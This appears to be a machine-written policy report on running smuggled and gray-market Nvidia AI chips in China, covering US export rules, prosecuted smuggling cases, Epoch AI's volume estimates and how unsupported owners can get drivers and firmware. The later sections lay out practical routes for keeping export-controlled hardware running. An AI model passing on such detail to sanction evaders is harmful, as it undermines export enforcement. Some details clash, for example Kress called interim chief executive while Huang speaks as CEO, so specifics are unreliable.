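# Running smuggled and gray-market Nvidia AI chips in China without the maker's support

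## What are gray-market AI chips, and why will Nvidia not service them in China?

Gray-market AI chips are genuine AI processors that traders sell outside the maker's authorised channels. In China, most of them come from Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the training of large AI models. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022, but smugglers had still brought in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

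Owners of gray-market Nvidia chips in China cannot send a faulty one back to Nvidia or call its engineers. How well they manage without that help affects how much the export rules achieve. Their experience also matters for proposals to limit AI computing by international agreement, because a government that hid chips from inspectors would have to run them without the maker's open help.

In this report, a smuggled chip is one brought into China in breach of US export rules. An unsupported chip is one whose owner cannot get a warranty, repairs, parts or technical help from Nvidia or its partners. The gray market also includes chips that were never smuggled, such as those a Chinese company bought lawfully in 2021 and now sells through a broker.

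### The hardware

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because such chips were originally made for video games. The A100 dates from 2020. The H100 and H200 belong to the next generation, Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to the one after that, Blackwell. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory could. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster HBM.

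Data centers usually run AI chips in eight-GPU servers, where the GPUs share one board and fast links let them work on the same model together. Companies train large models on clusters of many such servers. Nvidia now also sells rack-scale systems, such as the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet whose 72 GPUs work as one machine.

This hardware needs firmware and a driver to run. Firmware is low-level code, stored on the hardware or loaded into it at start-up, that initializes and controls the chip. The driver is a program on the host computer that all other programs need in order to use the accelerator. Nvidia writes both and keeps updating them.

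### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. The first ban, in September 2022, covered the A100, which had been on sale for more than two years, and the H100, which Nvidia had not yet launched, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. General controls on advanced chips followed in October 2022.

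Nvidia responded with weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800, and BIS then tightened its rule. The change took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS changed the performance measures that decide whether a chip needs a licence, and it began to require licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The second requirement is still in force, as BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, after exporters had asked about it.

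Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has roughly 15% of the H100's computing power but fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the US Commerce Department required licences for the H20 too. The US government reversed that decision in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, so the reversal increased supply less than it might have.

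Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, the agency reviews H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. To qualify for this review, a chip must stay under two ceilings. One is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but Blackwell chips such as the B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, do not. For chips that qualify, an exporter may ship to China no more than half the number it has shipped for use in the United States, an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen whoever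 uses the chips remotely.

Few H200s then reached the mainland, this time mainly because of Chinese restrictions. Washington approved ten buyers. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent were getting the first deliveries, but that each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By early November, some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the past quarter and was no longer shipping any. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's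 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. This had been legal because BIS had held since 2009 that selling remote computing was not an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

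BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, through which it believes chips are diverted. Buyers in those countries are exempt if their headquarters are in the United States. The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

### Four groups of chips, and which of them Nvidia may support

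What Nvidia may do for a chip in China depends on how it got there.

Chinese companies could freely and legally buy A100s until September 2022, but a replacement would be a new export, which needs a licence. BNN Bloomberg reported that Nvidia cannot legally provide repairs or replacements for restricted products in China, though the law may be somewhat less strict than that. The export regulations contain a general exception for one-for-one replacement parts in lawfully exported equipment, and the A100 falls well below the January 2026 ceilings, so a licence is at least conceivable. Free repairs would have ended anyway, because Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years and would have run out on the last of these chips around the autumn of 2025. The ban came before the H100's launch, so any H100 that was running in China before 2026 almost certainly came in against US rules.

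Chips that Nvidia designed for China and sold there legally are the easiest case. Nvidia is allowed to support the H20 like any other product unless the US government restricts it again, as it did between April and July 2025, when a replacement H20 would have needed a licence. The same applies to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, according to the AsiaOne story on the Hong Kong stockpile. Old A800s and H800s, like the A100s, were lawful when sold but have since been restricted.

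Nvidia may support the H200s that arrived under licence in 2026, within the terms of the licence, but the chips can easily lose that status through resale. BIS kept its presumption of denial for transfers inside China, so an approved buyer who sells H200s to another Chinese company without a new licence breaks US rules, and Nvidia must then treat the chips like smuggled ones. On a plain reading of the rules, the same would apply to many second-hand A100s.

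The remaining group is smuggled chips: H100s, H200s imported without a licence, and all Blackwell chips. Nvidia may not support them at all.

### The ban on servicing

The reason is General Prohibition Ten, a clause of the US Export Administration Regulations set out in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item under the regulations if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. No licence exception applies. In an explanation for exporters, the American firm GW Thompson Law calls the clause open-ended and expansive compared with the other nine general prohibitions, which are fairly specific.

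The prohibition depends on the individual chip's history, not its model. BIS began to license H200s in January 2026, but the prohibition still covers those that had already been smuggled into China. Nvidia could therefore commit an offence by repairing a smuggled H200 even if it could lawfully repair an identical, licensed one in the same data hall.

Nvidia would have a poor defence if it deliberately didn't ask where a chip came from, because the regulations treat awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge of it. A request to repair a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, in Shenzhen is itself close to proof of a violation. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* repeats the ban as a separate violation and sets penalties of up to $1 million in fines and up to 20 years in prison for a person who wilfully breaks the rules. BIS can also take away a company's right to export,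 which would be far worse for Nvidia than a fine.

The ban also applies to non-Americans. Another part of the regulations, BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, deals with old shipments to Libya and restates the prohibition as binding any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". A repair shop in Shenzhen therefore technically breaks US law when it fixes a smuggled H100, and so does the owner who switches the chip back on. BIS can do little about either while they stay in China. Server makers and distributors with business elsewhere have much more to lose, so an owner cannot expect Nvidia's partners to service the chip instead.

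BIS treats servicing as something the rules can stop. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, BIS said that, "until further notice", genuine data-center operators who otherwise comply need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

Nvidia's public argument is practical as well as legal. A spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that using restricted products without approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia had an interest in people believing this, because members of Congress were then proposing to make chips trackable after sale, and the case for tracking is weaker if smuggled chips are useless. The BNN Bloomberg story that carried the quote also reported that about a dozen Chinese firms were already repairing smuggled chips.

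### Does the ban cover software that anyone can download?

Nvidia can easily refuse to replace a board, but withholding a driver posted on a public web page is harder because Nvidia does not know who downloads it or for which chip. No published BIS guidance appears to settle whether General Prohibition Ten applies to such downloads.

There is a reasonable argument that offering a driver for download counts as servicing a smuggled chip. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Even if the driver needs no licence, the smuggled chip is still an item under the regulations, and a new driver that fixes a fault in it is a service in the ordinary sense of the word.

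A violation, however, requires knowledge. Nvidia knows generally that some downloads end up on smuggled chips, but when it posts one file for the whole world, it is not supporting any particular chip that it knows was smuggled. The regulations also exclude software that its owner has published without restrictions on redistribution. The open-source parts of Nvidia's driver fit that description, but the proprietary parts fit it less well because they come with licence terms.

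The most likely reading is that the ban allows posting a driver for everyone but forbids helping a known owner of smuggled chips. An engineer who logs in to diagnose a fault on a B200 in Shenzhen is servicing that chip, whatever the status of the software. This reading is inferred from the text, and BIS could take a stricter view. Even this reading would not protect the owner under US law, because the clause also forbids using a smuggled chip.

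### The same chips under Chinese law

According to BNN Bloomberg and Epoch AI, China does not enforce American export rules, and buying, selling and repairing Nvidia's chips there is not illegal. Public tenders show that the Chinese government and military have bought banned models. Even so, the repairers who spoke to Reuters would not give their names, for fear of attention from American or Chinese authorities.

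Beijing also restricts imports of the H20 and H200, because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. A trader who smuggles in H200s may well break Chinese import rules, even if the eventual owner does nothing wrong by running or repairing them. Prices have climbed because both governments are limiting supply. One person told Reuters that an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (close to $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier.

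## How do the chips reach Chinese buyers, how many have, and what arrives?

Most of the smuggled computing power that investigators have traced left the factory in new, complete servers. Companies in Southeast Asia bought the servers, falsely claiming they would use them there. Couriers with chips in their luggage carry very little. Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that together involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of that power.

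The route affects how easily the final buyer can run the chips. The manufacturer of a complete eight-GPU server has already assembled and tested the boards, cooling and power supplies, so a data-center technician can install the server much like any other. A buyer of loose chips has to build the machine first.

The trade seems to have become large only after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. In written testimony to the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before that month, but that industry sources described big H100 operations by early 2024. The timing makes sense because Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until the October rules. In mid-2024 the news site The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of H100 deals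 worth more than $100 million.

### Couriers and market traders

The smallest entries in Epoch AI's list are a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. Loads this small probably consist of loose cards, since a card fits in a suitcase and an eight-GPU server takes several people to lift. A card also fits into an ordinary server, but it lacks the shared board and fast links of an eight-GPU server, so loose cards are better for running models or training small ones than for training large ones.

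Inside China, traders sell the chips fairly openly. A July 2025 Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, found sellers advertising B200s, H200s and H100s on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Hundreds of traders and data-center suppliers used online groups to match supply with demand. Sellers' pictures and videos of packaging and installation showed the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus, which build servers around Nvidia's chips. All three companies said they complied strictly with export laws, and there was no suggestion that they knew of the sales. Branded servers are useful to buyers because they are standard models with published manuals.

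Some of these traders deal in large quantities. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores in 2024 that claimed to sell restricted chips, according to Epoch AI. One vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave stock figures, server listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs and card listings around 400. The report calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and two brokers may advertise the same server.

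Little is known about the warranties these sellers offer. A trader who really has several hundred GPUs in stock could replace a failed one, and would have good reason to if the customer might order again, but one who sells through a social media account can easily disappear.

### Front companies and freight

Larger quantities travel as ordinary freight. A company outside China orders the servers, lies to the manufacturer about who will use them, and sends them on. The goods often pass through several countries and front companies, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, and smugglers falsify the export papers and mislabel the contents to get them through customs.

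In one American case, three defendants allegedly used the names of companies in Thailand. According to the Department of Justice, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and 600 of the servers contained a chip that needed an export licence. In another case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Department of Justice reported that authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in the wider investigation. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China. A plea deal is much firmer evidence than an indictment, but this one covers only about 1% of the chips on Epoch AI's list.

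The most recent large case is against Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that EarthMade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and routed them through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents. Kovar reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had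 gone to a buyer in China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 on the smuggling charge, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

The 27 servers cost about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight.

To train large models, a buyer must also connect the servers with switches and cables that don't come with them. The American charges concern servers and GPUs, so they contain little about how Chinese buyers get this networking equipment. Some of it may come from the same suppliers. According to Kovar, EarthMade appears to have also resold Nvidia's networking switches, though nothing in the charges suggests that it smuggled any.

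Investigators have also found smaller shipments in trade records. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of roughly the price of one server per shipment.

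### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers widely reported to come from the Californian company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

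Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply an average price of about $31,000 per GPU in this case, so $510 million would have bought around 2,000 eight-GPU servers.

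The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff. They reused some of the replicas when a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

This trick suggests that buyers got the real servers in good condition, because the smugglers had to make the replicas look right but had no need to open or alter the machines they sent to China. Prosecutors don't say whether the real servers kept their stickers. Allen cites an earlier report by The Information in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers that had already left onto other machines, which would leave the originals intact. Removing a sticker would not hide a GPU's identity, since Nvidia's data-center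 GPUs also store a serial number that software can read.

But Supermicro's records would list the Southeast Asian company as the owner, so a buyer in Shenzhen could not make a warranty claim without revealing the diversion. That company could perhaps make the claim instead, but only while it kept pretending to have the servers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*). His trial will not start until March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant. In August it said that a board-led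 investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026). Sun's plea makes the basic story much harder to doubt, but it doesn't establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became one of the biggest buyers of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is the basis for suspecting that Megaspeed's chips went to China. C4ADS reports that the company's ownership is also complicated and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

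Nvidia disputes that any chips are missing. It said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses and located the missing hardware, without saying how many chips the warehouses held. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises later Bloomberg reporting that weakens this defence. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low.

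Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. The records place these chips in Malaysia, not China. The evidence of diversion is weaker than in the Supermicro case because it consists of press reports about an inventory gap, with no guilty plea or indictment.

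If Megaspeed's chips did go to China, some may have arrived used, after running in a Malaysian data center. GB300s would be harder to install than ordinary servers if they came in liquid-cooled cabinets. Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, so a company outside China can keep getting Nvidia's parts even while it is under suspicion.

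### Purchases by Chinese universities

C4ADS also found some of the final buyers by searching Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of them have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. That is enough chips for only seven eight-GPU servers, but C4ADS covered only about six months of records and counted only chips the documents named.

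The universities bought the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars, through companies without the usual credentials. Buying this way probably makes the chips easier to use, because the customer can require a contractor who sells a larger system to install it, and can withhold payment if it doesn't work. It also lets an institution get restricted chips without dealing directly with a smuggler. If something breaks, though, the contractor would have to find a repairer or a replacement on the gray market.

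### Epoch AI's estimate

Nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected, so the total number of smuggled chips has to be estimated rather than counted from known cases. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of sales inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values for each unknown.

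Epoch AI starts its diversion estimate from the twelve cases, which exclude attempts known to have failed, and discounts them for doubtful evidence. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers and zero to 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips went to China. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, keeping a median of 80% of the reported amount.

Epoch AI estimates the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light. Its median is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). It based this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

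In a rough calculation, middle values for the two big cases reduce the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 190,000, and the general discount reduces that to about 150,000. If this is a quarter of the true total, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of the 2024 ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or about 120,000 chips in all.

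For April to July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, Epoch AI allows for much bigger sellers because the Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI then raises the total because it assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass vendors, with end users arranging the imports themselves. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

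Blending the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, gives a final median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The blended interval is narrower than either original because high draws from one estimate partly cancel low draws from the other. Several cases appear in both lists, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than this interval.

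Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a judgement. The EarthMade case shows how a large scheme can stay hidden. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the indictment came five months after Epoch published its estimate, and EarthMade is not on Epoch's list. Even if all the allegations are true, the case would add only about 3% to the documented total.

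Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips, enough for about 58,000 eight-GPU servers. Its estimate in H100 equivalents is higher because Blackwell chips such as the B200 each count as more than two H100s. The physical count is the better guide to maintenance needs, because a faulty B200 is still one faulty chip. Epoch AI thinks more of the chips arrived in 2025 than in 2024. If they were new, as the large smuggling cases suggest, Nvidia's normal three-year warranty would still cover most of them for a lawful owner.

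### How the estimate compares with others

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to project a figure for 2025. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so their results are comparable. The unit doesn't account for memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

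| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, total | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
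| H100-equivalents, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes more powerful chips. It assumes about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, which has a larger share of A100s. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation both support a large Blackwell share.

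The estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its resale estimate, so a mistake in the assumed number of vendors or their sales would affect all three.

Customs data give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3.2 billion would correspond to roughly 100,000 GPUs at the average price in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But it is roughly what we would expect if smugglers hid the servers' destination when exporting them from Malaysia and declared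 them honestly in China, where importing them was mostly legal.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's AI total but only about 3% of the world's, so the trade could matter little to Nvidia's sales. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, told The Economist that smuggled chips supplied between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024.

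### What buyers pay

Gray-market prices have changed a lot. In three of Epoch AI's cases from 2024 and 2025, Chinese buyers paid about $50,000 per GPU, or around $400,000 for eight. EarthMade allegedly bought servers for about $280,000 in the United States, so the middlemen's margin was large. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price.

By the autumn of 2025, that premium had almost disappeared for some models. Reuters reported that the price of an eight-GPU H200 server had tripled to close to $900,000 by the end of October 2026, which implies a price of around $300,000 a year earlier, not far above what EarthMade paid for its servers. Smugglers were apparently bringing in enough chips in 2025 to keep H200s fairly cheap, which fits the distributor's comparison with a seafood market.

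The price jump in 2026 suggests that supply fell behind demand. Prosecutors had broken up several large operations, and Beijing was holding back licensed H200s. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so the price is one of the few public clues to how the trade has gone since. At the October price, a server works out to more than $110,000 per H200, so even an expensive repair is worth trying before the owner buys another.

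## What does Nvidia's support supply, and can owners get firmware and drivers without it?

Nvidia's public position is that smuggled chips are not worth having without its help. In July 2025, its spokesperson called the use of restricted products a nonstarter and said owners would lack approved "hardware, software, and technical support", which only Nvidia and its authorised partners could supply, BNN Bloomberg reported. The same month, Nvidia responded to the Financial Times investigation by calling data centers built from smuggled products "a losing proposition", according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). It used the phrase again after the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, adding that it provides no service or support for such systems (Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026)). In June,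 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told shareholders that AI infrastructure built with diverted chips would fail, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

Buyers seem to disagree, given the prices they pay. Huang himself told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

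The 2025 statement groups together things that Nvidia distributes differently. Anyone can download some of them for free, while others are only for paying customers with a valid warranty.

| Part of support | Who can get it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, CUDA and related libraries | Anyone, by public download | The GPU cannot run programs |
| Firmware for Nvidia's own DGX servers | Customers with a support account | The installed version keeps working, without fixes |
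| Firmware for other makers' servers | Server makers' customers; Dell describes a search on its public support site | The same |
| Software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines | Paying customers, or anyone who registers for a 90-day trial | Sharing is limited; whole-GPU training is unaffected |
| Everyday diagnostic tools | Anyone, by public download | Faults take longer to find |
| Nvidia's full hardware test, the field diagnostic | Customers, through the server maker | The owner cannot easily confirm that a GPU is faulty |
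| Engineers' help | Customers who buy a support package | The owner's staff must solve problems themselves |
| Replacement of failed parts | Owners with a valid warranty or contract | The owner must repair the part or buy another |

### Drivers and CUDA

Nvidia's statement is weakest on software. A program that trains an AI model sends its calculations through CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs, to the driver. Large jobs also use NCCL, a library that moves data between GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server needs a program called Fabric Manager to set up the switches that link its GPUs. If Fabric Manager isn't running, CUDA programs generally won't start.

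Nvidia's data-center drivers, CUDA, Fabric Manager and NCCL are all free. Nvidia posts the first three on public pages and in the online repositories from which Linux servers install software, and it doesn't ask for a serial number or proof of purchase. NCCL is open source.

The driver also includes some of the firmware. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain a small processor that helps manage the chip, and the driver loads that processor's code each time the driver starts. An owner who installs a new driver therefore also gets the matching version of this code.

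Nvidia would find it hard to withhold drivers only from smuggled chips, because one driver package covers many models. The H20, for example, belongs to the same generation as the H100 and uses the same driver. If Nvidia blocked downloads from China, it would cut off its lawful customers there, and owners of smuggled chips could still get the driver from abroad.

Server makers also publish much of the know-how. Cisco's public setup guide for one of its GPU servers, the UCS C880A M8, covers firmware upgrades, the operating system, the GPU software, the network adapters and the final checks (Cisco, 2026). A competent technician with an identical server could follow it without contacting Cisco.

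The support packages listed by Nvidia (2025) cover CUDA, the GPU drivers and NCCL, the same products that everyone else downloads. Customers pay for the right to ask for help when one of them malfunctions. An unsupported owner who finds a bug has to work around it or wait for a fix. The wait may be short for a common fault in a common server, since lawful customers will hit the same bug and Nvidia will put the fix in a public release. It could be very long for an odd machine assembled from loose chips, because perhaps nobody else has that problem.

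### Where the firmware comes from

Firmware stored on the hardware is harder to get than the driver. In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs, the switches between them, the motherboard, the power supplies and the baseboard management controller (BMC) each have their own firmware. The BMC is a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely.

The source of a server's firmware depends on which company's name is on the server. Nvidia sells complete servers under the name DGX, and it sells an eight-GPU board, called HGX, to other manufacturers that build servers around it. Nvidia's public *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* directs DGX owners to the company's Enterprise Support Portal, which is for customers.

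But most of the smuggled servers that investigators have traced were not DGX machines, so their owners would normally get firmware from the company that built the server. This confuses lawful owners too. In *Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone with A100s in a Dell server asked whether they needed an enterprise account to update them. The reply said to use the portal for a DGX A100, but to check first whether the server was one.

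Dell is fairly open with GPU firmware. One of its *PowerEdge* support articles explains how to find it, using the H100 as an example. The owner searches Dell's support site for the GPU's name and "firmware update", then follows the link to a page with installation instructions. The article mentions neither a login nor a support contract, and it applies to dozens of servers, including the XE9680, Dell's eight-GPU H100 machine. Some files may still be restricted, but an owner of a smuggled Dell server would have a good chance of getting the firmware.

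Dell also packages firmware for the H100 board itself. Another Dell *PowerEdge* article describes a common way for that update to fail. The server's management controller doesn't list the GPU board while the server is switched off, so an update started then can fail its inventory check. A gray-market owner could find this explanation as easily as a lawful owner could.

Supermicro, Asus and other server makers set their own rules, so access varies by brand. A file kept behind a customer login is also not very secret, because thousands of companies worldwide have legitimate copies. Firmware would be much easier to smuggle than a server, but there is no public evidence of a trade in Nvidia firmware.

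### Why makers sign firmware

Even excellent engineers can't write substitute firmware, because Nvidia's hardware checks where its firmware came from. Nvidia's *Version 1.0.0*, the notes for the first DGX H100 firmware release, already lists files with "prod-signed", short for production-signed, in their names.

A cryptographic signature uses a pair of keys. The maker runs the finished firmware through a hash function, which reduces the file to a short fingerprint, and uses a private key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. The hardware holds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it. Before accepting the firmware, the hardware recomputes the file's fingerprint and uses the public key to check the signature. If even one bit of the file has changed, the fingerprint is different and the check fails. The public key can't be used to make a new signature, so only the holder of the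 private key can produce firmware that the hardware will accept.

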